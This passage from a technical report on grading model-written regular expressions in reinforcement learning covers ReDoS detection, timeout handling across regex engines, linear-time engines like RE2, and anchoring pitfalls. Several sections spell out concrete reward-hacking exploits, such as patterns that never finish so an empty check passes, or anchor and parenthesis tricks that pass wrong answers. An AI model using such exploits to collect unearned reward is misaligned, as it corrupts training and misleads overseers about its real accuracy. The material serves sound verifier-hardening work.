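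Static tools work out these parts from the structure of the pattern. Dynamic tools change strings at random and keep those that take longest to match. Hybrid tools build a string from the structure and then time it. PufferDoS, by Xu and colleagues, is a hybrid that also chooses and orders the characters to cause as much backtracking as possible. They compared it with an earlier tool, RENGAR, on 17,962 slow regexes. PufferDoS needed strings that were on average 97 to 3,872 times shorter than RENGAR's to reach matching times of 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds.

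Short strings matter because programs often limit their input. In one case Xu and colleagues describe, a static tool's string needed 500,000 characters to cause a delay of about ten seconds, but the program passed only the first 1,000 characters to the regex. PufferDoS still found a string that caused a delay within that limit. A verifier could likewise set a limit at the longest string the task has to handle, and reject a regex only if a string within that limit makes it slow. Its designer would then have to decide what reward to give for an unfinished match.

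### Why one detector is a weak reward signal

ReDoS detectors disagree so often that the choice of detector largely determines the result. Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools*, ran five detectors on RegExLib and on regexes from programs with known ReDoS faults. Of the 1,411 regexes flagged by at least one detector, 1,051 were flagged by only one, and just 5 were flagged by all five.

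The table compares their results for RegExLib with those of Khanmohammadi and colleagues for ChatGPT's code. Each figure is the share of regexes that the detector flagged. The figures for ReScue exclude regexes on which it timed out, which were 31% of the ChatGPT regexes and 24% of those in RegExLib.

| Detector | Method | ChatGPT's code | RegExLib |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRegex | static | 47% | 21% |
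| ReDoSHunter | hybrid | 22% | 10–18% |
| ReScue | dynamic | 2% | 7% |
| Revealer | hybrid | 1% | 7% |
| RAT | static | not used | 3% |

ReDoSHunter's result is a range because Mahassadi and colleagues count each type of slow pattern separately, and one regex can contain several. ChatGPT wrote slow regexes more often than the people who contributed to RegExLib according to the first two detectors, but less often according to the next two.

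Some of the disagreement comes from false alarms. Mahassadi and colleagues suspect that many of SafeRegex's warnings are wrong, because other detectors seldom confirm them. But detectors also miss real faults. A regex behind a security fault reported in 2018 contains a typical slow pattern, yet neither RAT nor SafeRegex flagged it. None of the five detectors gave a definite warning about another regex that the researchers considered obviously slow.

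In training, these errors would be systematic, like those of SoftRegex's learned judge. If the detector keeps missing slow regexes written in a certain way, the policy would learn to write them that way. False alarms would push it away from good regexes. With SafeRegex as the detector, a fifth of the regexes in RegExLib would lose their reward.

Mahassadi and colleagues propose combining the detectors. Their rule counts a regex as vulnerable if it meets any of three conditions:

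- ReDoSHunter and Revealer both flag it.
- At least two of ReScue, RAT and SafeRegex flag it.
- A dynamic tool flags it or runs out of time, and a static tool also flags it.

The rule flags 15% of RegExLib. The researchers developed it by trying different versions and inspecting samples by hand, so nobody knows its error rate on new regexes. The rule would be harder to evade than any single detector, but a policy could still learn forms that it misses.

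A detector's warning is more useful to a verifier if it includes a string that should make the match slow. The verifier can run the answer on that string in its own engine and withhold the reward only if the match is slow, which removes the false alarms. This still misses faults that no detector finds. If the task allows only plain regular syntax, a restriction that also makes equivalence decidable, the verifier can also test the answer's NFA for infinite ambiguity without needing a string that triggers the slow match.

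### Avoiding ambiguity from the start

Repairing a slow regex does not always work. Mahassadi and colleagues tested RegexScalpel, a program that rewrites slow regexes, often by capping a repetition at a number such as 500. In one set of 36 vulnerable regexes, 17 were still vulnerable by the combined rule after rewriting. A cap also changes which strings the regex matches, so a repaired answer could fail an exact equivalence test that the slow original passed.

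A generator can instead avoid ambiguity while it builds the expression. FlashRegex, a program Yeting Li and colleagues published in 2020, produces deterministic regexes from examples. In a deterministic regex, the next character always determines which part of the expression must match it. After a capital in `[A-Z]+[0-9]{4}`, another capital continues the loop and a digit ends it, so the engine never has to choose between alternatives. Hassan and colleagues describe the approach as a way to repair slow regexes too, with a person supplying good examples.

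A designer could also require a model's regexes to be deterministic, but some tasks would then have no acceptable answer. For example, no deterministic regex describes the strings of a's and b's whose second letter from the end is an a. The ordinary regex for them, `(a|b)*a(a|b)`, is short, correct, and not slow, because each string can match it in only one way.

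## What happens to the reward when a match does not finish

A slow pattern can run for hours on a single string. To keep training going, the designer has to stop the match at some point, which leaves the verifier without a result for that string. If the verifier records "no match" for a string the pattern should reject, the pattern gets credit for rejecting it. How easily this happens depends partly on the matcher, because Python, PHP and .NET each handle an unfinished match differently.

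### Interrupting a match in Python

Python's re module has no built-in time limit, so a grader has to interrupt the match from outside. It could use a signal, a message from the operating system to a running program, such as an alarm that goes off after a set number of seconds. It could also run the match in one thread, a sequence of instructions within the program, and watch the clock in another.

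Python's source code shows that signals can interrupt a long regex match, although according to *signal.rst*, the page on signals in the version 3.14 manual, such a match may run uninterrupted whatever signals arrive. Hoyt (2003) proposed that the matcher check for signals, because his program's limit on processor time had failed to stop runaway matches. In 2007 Ralf Schmitt found that frequent checks slowed matching by about 50%, so he reduced them to one every 4,096 steps. Batista added that version to Python in January 2008. Schmitt's test program set a one-second alarm on a match that would otherwise take over a minute, and required it to stop within three seconds.

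Until a fix in CPython (2023), the standard implementation of Python, each new match restarted the count of steps, so a search made up of many short matches could run for a long time without reaching a check. The count now carries over from one match to the next.

A second thread can't stop the match, because standard Python has a global interpreter lock, which lets only one thread execute Python code at a time. As abacabadabacaba (2015) pointed out on Python's bug tracker, the matcher holds this lock until it finishes, so the second thread can't run.

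Wikimedia's *Why don't timeouts work during long regular expression matching?* describes how a service that scored Wikipedia edits got stuck in 2017 on a Spanish edit containing "JAJAJAJA" ("hahaha"). The programmers reduced the slow pattern to `(j+[aeiou]*)*(\b)`, where `\b` matches the edge of a word. Their thread-based timeout was set to 15 seconds, but the match was still running after an hour. A signal-based timeout of two seconds stopped it almost exactly on time.

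The new timeout then broke the service's tests, which ran the scoring code in a parallel thread. Python allows only the main thread to set a signal handler, the code that runs when a signal arrives. A training program that grades answers in worker threads would have the same problem. The alarm signal also exists only on Unix-like systems.

Running the match in a separate process avoids these restrictions. If no result arrives in time, the grader kills the process. On Unix, it can use a signal that the process cannot block or ignore. The programmer who started *Add an opt-in timeout parameter to re to mitigate catastrophic backtracking*, a discussion on Python's forum, considers this the only reliable method with the standard library, although passing data between processes takes extra time. A separate package, regex, has a timeout setting.

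### PHP's third return value

PHP's matcher limits backtracking by counting steps instead of seconds. The default limit is 1,000,000, according to PHP's *Runtime Configuration*. The manual page for PHP's matching function, *preg_match*, lists three return values: 1 for a match, 0 for no match and `false` for a failure. An `if` statement treats 0 and `false` alike, so the page recommends `===`, which distinguishes them. But the first example on the page uses a plain `if`, so it would print "A match was not found." after a failure.

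Even a short string can reach the limit. The example in PHP's *preg_last_error* runs the pattern `(?:\D+|<\d+>)*[!?]` on "foobar foobar foobar", where `\D` means any character except a digit. The pattern can't match because the 20-character string has no exclamation mark or question mark, but the engine reaches the limit before it can rule out a match.

Suppose a designer adds a string of 30 capital letters to the negatives of the order-number task to catch slow patterns. The nested expression `([A-Z]+)+[0-9]{4}` would need over a billion attempts to reject this string. PHP stops much earlier and returns `false`. If the grader mistakenly counts this as a rejection, the slow pattern earns a point.

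In that case the recorded verdict is at least the one that the engine would eventually have reached. This expression gets credit for a rejection it would never have made:

`([A-Z]+)+!|[A-Z].{5,}`

The second alternative accepts any string of six or more characters that begins with a capital, including the string of 30 capitals. But the engine tries the first alternative first, and reaches its limit while dividing the run of capitals in every possible way and looking for an exclamation mark after each division. The expression would score 6/7 if the engine had enough time to finish, but the careless grader gives it 7/7.

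drew (2010) reported in *Docs say preg_match() returns FALSE on error, but it returns int(0)* that PHP 5.3.3 returned an ordinary 0 when it reached the limit. Even careful grader code could detect the failure only by calling a second function that gives the last error. PHP's developers fixed this in November 2010.

### Exceptions in .NET

A program can give .NET's matcher a time limit. If the match exceeds it, the matcher throws a RegexMatchTimeoutException, as the proposal on Python's forum notes. An exception interrupts the program until other code handles it, so the grader can't treat the timeout as an ordinary return value.

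A grader can still count a timeout as a rejection, even if the timeout raises an exception. Graders need an exception handler because some answers have syntax errors. If that handler covers both compiling and matching and returns "no match" for any exception, it returns "no match" for a timeout too. The same is true of a Python grader whose alarm raises an exception.

| Matcher | What stops the match | What the grader receives | How it can become "no match" |
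|---|---|---|---|
| Python's re | an alarm, or killing a separate process | an exception, or no reply | the handler returns "no match" |
| PHP | a step limit | `false` | `if` treats `false` like 0 |
| .NET | a time limit | an exception | the handler returns "no match" |

### Five ways to score an unfinished match

A grader that does recognise an unfinished match still has to decide what to do with it. It has five main choices:

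- Score the answer zero.
- Drop the answer, so that it plays no part in the training step.
- Skip the string and score the answer on the remaining ones.
- Retry the match, perhaps with a longer limit.
- Pass the answer by default.

A retry can help if the computer was briefly busy, but it helps little with a pattern whose matching time grows exponentially. For the nested expression, each extra capital letter doubles the work, so doubling the time limit allows only one more letter. If the retry also fails, the grader still has to use one of the other four options.

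The grader leaves out any string whose match does not finish, so an unfinished match scores better than a wrong verdict. An answer that classifies six of seven strings correctly scores 6/7 if it gets the seventh wrong, but 6/6 if the match on the seventh never finishes.

In the extreme case, no strings are left. The expression `(.?){100}[!?]`, for example, has 100 optional characters followed by an exclamation mark or a question mark. The engine can assign the six characters of AB1234 to the 100 places in about 1.19 billion ways, all of which fail. Even the four characters of AB12 can be assigned in 3.9 million ways. With a tight enough limit, none of the six original matches would finish. An all-or-nothing grader might use Python's `all` function to check that every remaining verdict is correct. `all` returns true for an empty list, so the answer would earn the full reward.

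Passing by default gives the same result more directly. The expression would pass this way on almost any task whose test strings have at least a few characters. It is only 13 characters long, so a length penalty would favour it over the correct 16-character answer. Like the lists of trains in the earlier experiment, this trick works across many tasks, so training could make it more common if the policy already writes such expressions sometimes.

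A grader that treats a timeout as "no match" is harder to exploit, because the expression must still accept the positives within the time limit. The expression with 100 optional characters would fail, since the grader would record it as rejecting AB1234 too.

### The effect on a group of eight answers

Suppose the policy writes eight answers, of which two are right, four are wrong and two don't finish. The right answers have a reward of 1 and the wrong ones 0. The GRPO formula, which subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, gives these advantages:

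| Treatment of unfinished answers | Right | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score zero | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Drop | +1.41 | −0.71 | no update |
| Pass | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |

If an unfinished match scores zero, the group has two rewards of 1 and six of 0, as in the first section's example. An answer whose match doesn't finish then gets −0.58, the same as a wrong answer.

If the grader drops the unfinished answers, six remain, with a mean reward of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.71. If the grader passes the unfinished answers, half the group has a reward of 1, and the unfinished answers get the same advantage of +1 as the right ones.

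Dropping an answer from training because its match did not finish can make such answers more likely. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so when training makes wrong answers less likely, other answers must become more likely. Answers whose matches don't finish can gain some of that probability, and nothing directly reduces it. When a policy can't find the rule, training therefore favors these answers over wrong ones.

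A simplified policy shows how this can add up over many steps. It has only three possible answers, and it starts with a 25% probability of giving the right one, 50% the wrong one and 25% the unfinished one. Each answer has its own parameter, and training follows the average GRPO update. The table shows the probabilities when the right answer reaches 90%.

| Treatment | Right | Wrong | Unfinished |
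|---|---|---|---|
| Score zero | 90% | 5.6% | 4.4% |
| Drop | 90% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At the start, answers whose match doesn't finish make up a third of the failures. By the end, they make up 84% of the remaining failures if the grader drops them, compared with 44% if it scores them zero. Dropping them doesn't stop the policy from learning the right answer here, but it leaves these failures out of the grader's statistics, so the policy would appear to be right about 98% of the time.

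Discarding all eight answers whenever one doesn't finish would remove the advantage over wrong answers within the group, but it would also waste the two right answers. If the policy often wrote slow patterns for one kind of task, it would seldom learn from that kind of task.

These calculations only predict what a policy would learn. None of the training experiments in the earlier sections tested whether a policy learns to write slow regexes when unfinished matches earn a reward or escape a penalty.

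### When the computer is at fault

The main objection to scoring zero is that a correct answer may fail to finish because the computer is overloaded. If both unfinished answers in the example were correct, each should get +1.00 but would get −0.58, and training would make them less likely.

The harm this does depends on whether the delays are random. In some of the experiments that Gupta and Joshi survey, random errors in the reward did little damage. But on an overloaded computer, a correct expression that takes quadratic time is more likely to exceed the limit than one that takes linear time, so the policy would learn to avoid quadratic expressions. Whether that is a fault depends on how much the designer cares about speed.

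A generous time limit makes such errors unlikely when the test strings are short. In the discussion of Hoyt's patch, Schmitt measured about 3 microseconds for a match on a string of five letters. A limit of one second is over 300,000 times longer, so only a severe delay would stop such a match. The risk is greater when the test strings are long or the grader runs many matches at once.

### Separating slow answers from slow computers

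Running each match in its own process prevents one answer from delaying the others. Within a single Python process, a slow match holds the interpreter lock, so the other answers have to wait. If their time limits are already running, correct answers may time out. Separate processes also keep a crash in one match from stopping the others. In a comment on the manual page for PHP's matching function, a user reported that a long string had crashed PHP 5.2.5 on a Linux server.

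Separate processes still compete for the same processor. One remedy is to measure processor time instead of clock time. Python's ITIMER_VIRTUAL timer counts down only while the process is executing, so it excludes time spent waiting for other programs. The same match would still take more processor time on a slower processor.

A limit on steps, like the limit on states in an equivalence test, doesn't depend on processor speed. But PHP's experience shows two difficulties, the first of which is choosing the number. In *pcre.backtrack_limit too restrictive* (crisp, 2007), a user complained that the default limit, then 100,000, made many regexes fail, often quite simple ones. All 77 people who tried to reproduce the problem succeeded. PHP later raised the default to a million.

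Different versions of an engine may also count steps differently. In a 2015 report on PHP's bug tracker, the same test with the same limit of a million succeeded eight times out of eight in PHP 5 but only four times in PHP 7. One of PHP's developers suspected the cause was the newer version's just-in-time compiler, which translates patterns into machine code before running them. A verifier with a step limit should therefore keep the same engine, version and settings throughout a training run.

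The grader should also log its own faults separately from wrong answers. In August 2026, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler described this separation as part of Reasoning Core's design. They list timeouts among the problems that external solvers introduce, and they test generators and scorers independently so that "verifier failures cannot yield credit". In the March paper on Reasoning Core, Lacombe and colleagues describe time limits that grow with task difficulty and software that detects and kills stalled processes during data generation.

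The August rule excludes passing an unfinished answer by default. It also excludes skipping a string if doing so earns the answer credit it would not otherwise have had. It allows both scoring the answer zero and dropping it, since neither gives it a positive reward, although dropping still favours it over a wrong answer. The rule does not settle whether a slow regex that exhausts the matcher counts as a failure of the verifier or of the answer, since the answer caused the verifier to fail.

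Running the reference regex as a control can help show whether a timeout comes from the answer or from the computer or test. Whenever an answer times out, the grader runs the reference on the same string, in the same kind of process and with the same limit. On the run of 30 capitals, the correct order-number expression fails at the third character, so it should finish almost at once. If the reference finishes, the grader reruns the answer to rule out a brief delay, and scores the answer zero if it times out again. If the reference times out too, the problem is in the computer or the test, and the grader can log it and grade the whole group again later.

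## RE2 and other engines that match in linear time

A time limit stops a slow match after it has started, but a verifier can avoid most slow matches by using a different engine. RE2, a matching library that Google has used since 2006 and released to the public in 2010, matches in time linear in the length of the string. Google's release announcement, *RE2* (2010), gives two reasons for replacing backtracking engines: they could take exponential time, and their unlimited use of the stack (the memory for unfinished function calls) could crash servers.

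### Tracking all possible states at once

RE2 uses a method that Ken Thompson published in 1968. The engine reads the string once, from left to right, and keeps a set of all the states the pattern could be in. A state here means what the next character has to be. The nested expression `([A-Z]+)+[0-9]{4}` has six states: "letter", "digit 1" to "digit 4", and "done". On AB12, the set changes like this:

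| Characters read | Possible states |
|---|---|
| none | letter |
| A | letter, digit 1 |
| AB | letter, digit 1 |
| AB1 | digit 2 |
| AB12 | digit 3 |

The string ends before the set contains "done", so the engine rejects it.

A backtracking engine would explore a longer group and a second group as separate routes. Here both lead to "letter", which the set contains only once. The engine can safely merge them because, if two routes have read the same text and reached the same state, any continuation that works for one also works for the other. Barrière and Pit-Claudel (2023) call this the uniform-futures property in *Linear Matching of JavaScript Regular Expressions*.

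On a run of n capitals, the engine compares the first character with one state and each later character with two, making 2n − 1 comparisons in total. A backtracking engine may try all 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways of dividing the run. For 30 capitals, the first engine makes 59 comparisons, while the backtracking engine may try about 537 million divisions.

The set cannot contain more states than the pattern has, so the time is at most proportional to pattern size × string length. This limit also prevents `(.?){100}[!?]`, the expression in the previous section, from earning a reward by never finishing. On AB1234, the engine needs only 591 comparisons, so the match finishes and the expression fails on all three positives.

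### A DFA built on demand

Updating the whole set for every character is slow when the pattern is large, so RE2 stores the sets it has already computed. Each set is one state of a DFA, as in the exact equivalence test, but RE2 creates a state only when the string first leads to it. It also stores a link from each state to the next, so repeating a step takes a single lookup. In a comment in RE2's source code, Google (2016) describes the basic search as following one such link for each byte of the input. For the nested expression, only seven different sets can occur, including the empty one.

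Building the DFA on demand avoids the exponential growth in states that can make an equivalence test impractical. The complete DFA for `(a|b)*a(a|b){20}` has over two million states, but matching a 30-character string creates at most 31 of them.

RE2's parser, compiler and matching engines also work within a memory budget that the user can set, according to the project's introductory page, Google's *RE2, a regular expression library*. When engines of this type have stored too many DFA states, they generally go back to updating the sets of NFA states directly, as Varatalu, Veanes and Ernits (2024) explain in *RE#*. This is slower but still takes linear time.

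### Why RE2 has no backreferences or lookaround

RE2 doesn't support backreferences because they break the uniform-futures property. For example, `([A-Z])\1[0-9]{4}` matches an order number that begins with the same letter twice. After reading A or K, the matcher is at the same place in the pattern, but the next letter must be A in the first case and K in the second. The matcher would have to store the captured text as well as the state. Matching with backreferences is also NP-hard.

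RE2 also lacks lookaround, but recent research has shown that lookaround is compatible with linear time.

### Rust, Go and .NET

The standard regex engines of Rust and Go also match in linear time. *Regex engine internals as a library* describes several strategies used by Rust's regex crate. One tracks sets of states, and another builds a DFA on demand. A third backtracks but records each combination of state and string position to avoid exploring it twice. This record takes memory proportional to pattern size × string length, so the crate uses the strategy only for small patterns and short strings, which are what a regex verifier mostly handles.

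.NET's engine backtracks by default and has an optional non-backtracking mode. Barrière and Pit-Claudel point out that "linear" can mean linear in the string's length alone or in both the string's length and the pattern's size. The .NET mode aims only for the first, so doubling the pattern's size may quadruple the time. Rust's engine aims for both. The difference matters for a verifier because the policy writes the pattern and so controls its size.

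Varatalu and colleagues compared engines on 27 benchmarks, including three based on the regex behind the Cloudflare outage. They scored each engine by dividing its time on each benchmark by the fastest engine's time, then taking the geometric mean of these ratios, so a lower score is better.

| Engine | Backtracks | All 27 benchmarks | Three Cloudflare benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE# | no | 1.48 | 1.43 |
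| Rust regex | no | 2.54 | 1.38 |
| .NET, compiled | yes | 5.29 | 3.77 |
| .NET, non-backtracking | no | 9.14 | 27.7 |
| RE2 | no | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Python re | yes | 65.2 | 900 |
| Go regexp | no | 166 | 189 |

An engine that guarantees linear time can still be slower on ordinary work than one that backtracks. Go's engine was slower overall than Python's, and RE2 was slower than .NET's backtracking engine. The .NET engine also did well on the Cloudflare benchmarks, but it doesn't guarantee linear time on other patterns.

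These figures come from the creators of RE#, who left out benchmarks that needed features it lacks. The benchmarks also measure how quickly an engine finds every match in a text, whereas a verifier checks whole strings, often only a few characters long. For order numbers, the worst case matters much more than these averages.

### Adding features without losing linear time

RE# supports lookaround and adds two operators. `&` requires a string to match two patterns at once, and `~` matches whatever a pattern rejects. The engine uses derivatives, which Janusz Brzozowski published in 1964. The derivative of a pattern for a character is a pattern for what may follow that character. For `[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{4}`, the derivative for A is `[A-Z][0-9]{4}`, and the derivative for 7 is a pattern that matches no string. The engine handles `&` by taking the derivative of both sides, so it never has to go back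 and retry either one.

This helps with rules that combine several conditions. One set of benchmarks timed searches for passwords with at least one digit, one lowercase letter, one capital and one symbol. Without `&` or lookahead, a pattern has to list the possible orders of these characters. RE2 and Rust slowed sharply when the passwords reached nine characters, while RE# still processed hundreds of megabytes per second at 15 characters.

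RE# has weaknesses as a verifier. It finds one match in time linear in the string's length, but the number of DFA states can grow exponentially with the pattern's size. When Varatalu and colleagues described RE#, it could not fall back to direct set updates. By design, it also lacks lazy repetition, such as `+?`, so it would reject `(([9-a])+?)`, the reference regex in Reasoning Core's printed example.

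V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Node.js, backtracks by default but has a linear-time regex engine that users can turn on with a command-line setting. Barrière and Pit-Claudel found that this regex engine's time could grow exponentially with the size of the pattern when it contained plus signs. This can happen when plus signs are nested, because rewriting `r+` as `rr*` doubles the contents at every level. Their algorithm removes this growth.

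They also developed the first non-backtracking algorithms for lookaround. A matcher can find every position where a lookahead succeeds by scanning the string backwards once, then use the results during the main scan. Their method for unrestricted lookaround takes time and extra memory proportional to pattern size × string length. Some of their algorithms are now part of V8. In an April 2026 talk, *Semantics and algorithms for modern regexes*, Pit-Claudel outlined steps towards a linear-time engine with a mathematical proof of correctness.

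### Slowing a linear engine with counted repetition

A linear engine can expand a short pattern into a much larger one. Barrière and Pit-Claudel note that the leading linear engines handle a count such as `{1000}` by copying the repeated part. Nested counts multiply, so `((a{10}){10}){10}` becomes 1,000 copies of `a`.

In *Counting in Regexes Considered Harmful* (2022), Turoňová, Holík and colleagues used this to slow down non-backtracking engines. One of their examples is `%[^\x0d\x0a]{1000}`, from a tool that detects network attacks. The pattern matches a percent sign followed by 1,000 characters that are not line breaks. As in the earlier example with a's and b's, any recent percent sign could start the match, so the complete DFA has more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. One DFA state can combine up to 1,000 states of the pattern.

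Building the DFA on demand normally avoids this problem, because most strings lead to only a few DFA states. The team's program, GadgetCA, searches for text that leads to many different large DFA states. The engine then has to keep computing new states and can rarely reuse the ones it has stored.

The team ran GadgetCA on 8,099 real regexes whose repetition limits added up to more than 20. They repeated each generated text until it was about 50 megabytes long. The table shows how many regexes took longer than 10 or 100 seconds, and each engine's average time across the team's regexes on random text of the same length.

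| Engine | Over 10 s | Over 100 s | Average on random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| grep | 1,181 | 216 | 0.04 s |
| RE2 | 1,116 | 110 | 0.14 s |
| Rust regex | 295 | 96 | 0.07 s |
| SRM | 391 | 272 | 1.02 s |

SRM is a research engine whose method Microsoft later developed into .NET's non-backtracking mode. The attack slowed RE2 past 10 seconds on about 14% of these regexes, and counted repetition was the main cause. The team also attacked the 518 regexes that had over 1,000 DFA states among more than 435,000 with smaller counts or none. Only seven of those took over 100 seconds on any of these engines, and none did on RE2 or Rust.

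Su, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Effective Method of ReDoS Detection for Non-backtracking Engines*, objected that 50-megabyte inputs are rare in practice. Their own program generated a 100-kilobyte text that took RE2 6.3 seconds to process with `.*a.{300}`, compared with 0.12 seconds for GadgetCA's text of the same length. They also found slow patterns without counts like `{300}`. One of these, a regex for heart surgery terms, produced over a million DFA states and took 2.3 seconds.

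None of this breaks the linear guarantee, which allows a lot of time per character, provided that time doesn't keep growing with the string's length. The attack is almost harmless to a verifier with short test strings, since a 30-character string would take about two milliseconds at the rate of the 6.3-second match.

A better algorithm could help with long strings. Turoňová and colleagues also tested a prototype that stores counter values in sets instead of copying the repeated part. On one regex with a count of 1,000, the prototype took 2.8 seconds and RE2 took 228 seconds. They considered it too immature for production use, and it still exceeded 10 seconds on 121 of the 8,099 regexes. Later research, such as *Fast Matching of Regular Patterns with Synchronizing Counting*, continues this work.

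### Limits on pattern size

A huge pattern can overload a verifier even when the test strings are short, because the engine has to compile the pattern before it reads any string. The expression `([A-Z]{1000}){1000}` has only 19 characters, so a length penalty hardly affects it, but written out it contains a million character classes. Su and colleagues note that most engines limit repetition counts. A limit of 1,000 on each count would still allow this expression, so the verifier also needs a limit on the expanded size, or a memory budget like RE2's.

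With at most 10,000 states and strings of at most 30 characters, a match takes no more than about 300,000 comparisons. An answer that exceeds the size limit should get no reward, like one with a syntax error, and the grader should not record it as "no match".

### Finding every match

The linear-time guarantee covers finding a single match. Extracting all the dates from a document requires repeated searches, which together can take quadratic time even in RE2, Rust and Go. iev.ee's *the quadratic problem nobody fixed*, a March 2026 post by a developer of RE#, gives the example of `.*a|b` on a long run of `b`s. At each position, the engine scans the rest of the string for an `a`, finds none, matches a single `b`, and starts again at the next position. For 10,000 `b`s, that adds up to about 50 million steps.

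RE# now has an optional mode that finds the ends of all matches in one pass. On a difficult input of 50,000 characters, it cut the time from 1.8 seconds to 1.6 milliseconds. On ordinary patterns in the same post, it was 3 to 9 times slower than the normal mode, and it did not yet support lookaround. A verifier that only checks whether a whole string matches doesn't need this mode.

### Correct answers that use lookahead

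The main objection to RE2 as a verifier is that it rejects some correct answers. Suppose the task is to accept any string with at least one lowercase letter, one capital, one digit and one symbol from a given range. A natural answer with lookahead has 42 characters:

`(?=.*[a-z])(?=.*[A-Z])(?=.*[0-9]).*[!-/].*`

Listing all 24 orders of the four characters would replace the lookahead, but the pattern would be 743 characters long. Merging common beginnings would shorten it, but the answer would still be unnatural. The repeated letter in `([A-Z])\1[0-9]{4}` is easier to replace. Writing out the 26 pairs from AA to ZZ lengthens the pattern from 17 characters to 87.

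One option is to list the permitted syntax in the prompt. This is simple, treats all answers alike, and works well for tasks such as the order number, where the natural answer needs neither feature. However, training may then teach the model to avoid lookahead even when its users' engine supports it.

Alternatively, the verifier can send answers with lookahead or backreferences to a backtracking engine in a separate process with a time limit. This keeps more correct answers, but it also means that the syntax of the policy's answer determines which engine checks it. Adding a harmless lookahead to the expression that never finishes gives `(?=.)(.?){100}[!?]`, which RE2 can't compile, so it goes to the backtracking engine. If the verifier passes unfinished matches by default there, the old exploit works again. Using the second engine is safe only if an unfinished match gets no reward and the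 verifier runs the same tests as it does with RE2.

An engine that runs lookaround in linear time removes this choice for lookahead but not for backreferences. It is the best option when many tasks combine several conditions, if it supports the rest of the syntax the model uses and returns the match results the task requires.

### Wrong answers that match quickly

A linear engine prevents a policy from earning rewards through endless backtracking, but it doesn't prevent the other two failures. The overgeneral pattern `[A-Z].{5}` and the enumeration `AB1234|QZ0071|KT9090` still score 6/6 on the original test. The nested expression also still scores 6/6, and although it now runs quickly, it still accepts A1234.

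Removing lookahead blocks some ways of writing a wrong answer, such as `(?!A!!!!!$)[A-Z].{5}`, which patches the overgeneral pattern to reject one known counterexample. But `[B-Z].{5}|A[^!].{4}` rejects the same string without lookahead and still passes the original test.

A linear engine can also hide slow regexes from the designer. If a policy writes `([A-Z]+)+` during training, RE2 handles it without delay, so the reward doesn't penalize it. A user who later runs the same regex in Python may wait for hours. Several major engines have added defences against slow patterns, but Bhuiyan and colleagues found these don't always make matching linear. If the model's regexes will run on a backtracking engine, the verifier still needs to check them for slowness.

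## Anchors, flags and dialects that change the verdict

Whether a regex matches a string depends on the engine, the function the verifier calls, the flags it sets, and the dialect, which is the version of regex notation that a language or library uses. If the matching software behaves as the task intends, as the first section assumed, a verifier can err only by accepting wrong answers. Otherwise, it can also reject correct ones.

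### Search, match and full match

Python's `re.search` looks for a match anywhere in the string, `re.match` looks only at the beginning, and `re.fullmatch` requires the whole string to match. *re module* (Singh, 2022) added `re.fullmatch` to the manual's comparison of the other two. The table shows the three functions' verdicts for the correct order-number expression, `[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{4}`.

| String | `fullmatch` | `match` | `search` |
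|---|---|---|---|
| AB1234 | accept | accept | accept |
| AB12345 | reject | accept | accept |
| xAB1234 | reject | reject | accept |

All four expressions from the first section score 6/6 on the original six strings whichever matching function the verifier uses, so their scores don't identify the function. But a verifier that uses search also passes much shorter wrong answers. For example, `7|9|B123` scores 6/6 by search, although it accepts any text that contains a 7 or a 9. By full match, it rejects all three positives.

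Using search can also make the correct expression fail the check. With full match, the nested expression wrongly accepts the near miss ABC1234, while the correct expression rejects it. With search, the correct expression accepts it too, because the string contains BC1234.

The same thing happens in Reasoning Core's printed example. With full matching, the reference regex `(([9-a])+?)` classifies all fifteen strings correctly. With search, it accepts any string containing a character from its class, including three of the seven negatives: `7Ts` because of the T, `Í9.` because of the 9, and the string ending in `7^` because of the caret. The reference then scores 12/15, while the wrong answer `[A-Z]$`, which only checks that the string ends in a capital, scores 15/15.

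Lacombe and colleagues specify full matching for regex_following but don't mention it in their description of regex_induction. The regex_induction generator can't have used search, because it discards negatives that match the reference, and under search it would have discarded `7Ts`. The printed prompt requires only a regex that "matches" the positives. A model that takes this to mean a search, as in regex golf, could reasonably answer `[A-Z]$`, which scores 10/15 under full matching.

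### Anchors that leave gaps

An expression can use the anchors `^` and `$` to make a search cover the whole string. In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the string, according to Python's manual. A search with `^[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{4}$` therefore accepts AB1234 followed by a line break. `fullmatch` rejects that string even if the expression ends in `$`, because the match would have to include the line break.

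A verifier might instead put `^` before every answer and `$` after it. This goes wrong when the answer contains "or", because the bar divides the whole expression and each anchor then belongs to only one branch. The enumeration becomes

`^AB1234|QZ0071|KT9090$`

When used with search, this pattern accepts any string that begins with AB1234, contains QZ0071 or ends with KT9090, because the middle branch has no anchor. A wrong answer can benefit from this if its first and last branches are dummies. The verifier turns `x|7|9|B123|x` into `^x|7|9|B123|x$`, which scores 6/6 and still accepts any text that contains a 7 or a 9.

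Parentheses around the answer keep its branches together, as in `^(?:AB1234|QZ0071|KT9090)$`, where `(?:` opens a group that doesn't store its text. Before Python had `fullmatch`, programmers sometimes needed such a group as well as an end anchor, as a participant in *Rationale for re.search, re.match, and re.fullmatch*, a discussion on Python's forum, pointed out. But adding the group by joining pieces of text leaves another gap. The following answer is not a valid regex, because its parentheses don't pair up:

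`x)|7|9|B123|(?:x`

Inside the verifier's group, the answer `x)|7|9|B123|(?:x` becomes `^(?:x)|7|9|B123|(?:x)$`, which compiles and again scores 6/6. A verifier can block this by compiling the answer on its own first. Calling `fullmatch` on the unchanged answer avoids both problems.

Python also has `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the string. In many other engines, `\Z` can also match just before a final line break, and `\z` matches only at the very end. According to Python's *Support \z as a synonym for \Z in regular expressions*, the difference goes back to an error in an early version of PCRE, a library for Perl-style regexes. Python 3.14 added `\z`, so the expression `[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{4}\z` is correct in that version but doesn't compile in 3.13.

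Python's own tools can produce this mismatch. Avasam reported in *fnmatch.translate changed in an undocumented way in Python 3.14* that `fnmatch.translate`, which turns filename wildcards into regexes, ends each regex with `\Z` in version 3.13 and with `\z` in 3.14.

### Flags inside the answer

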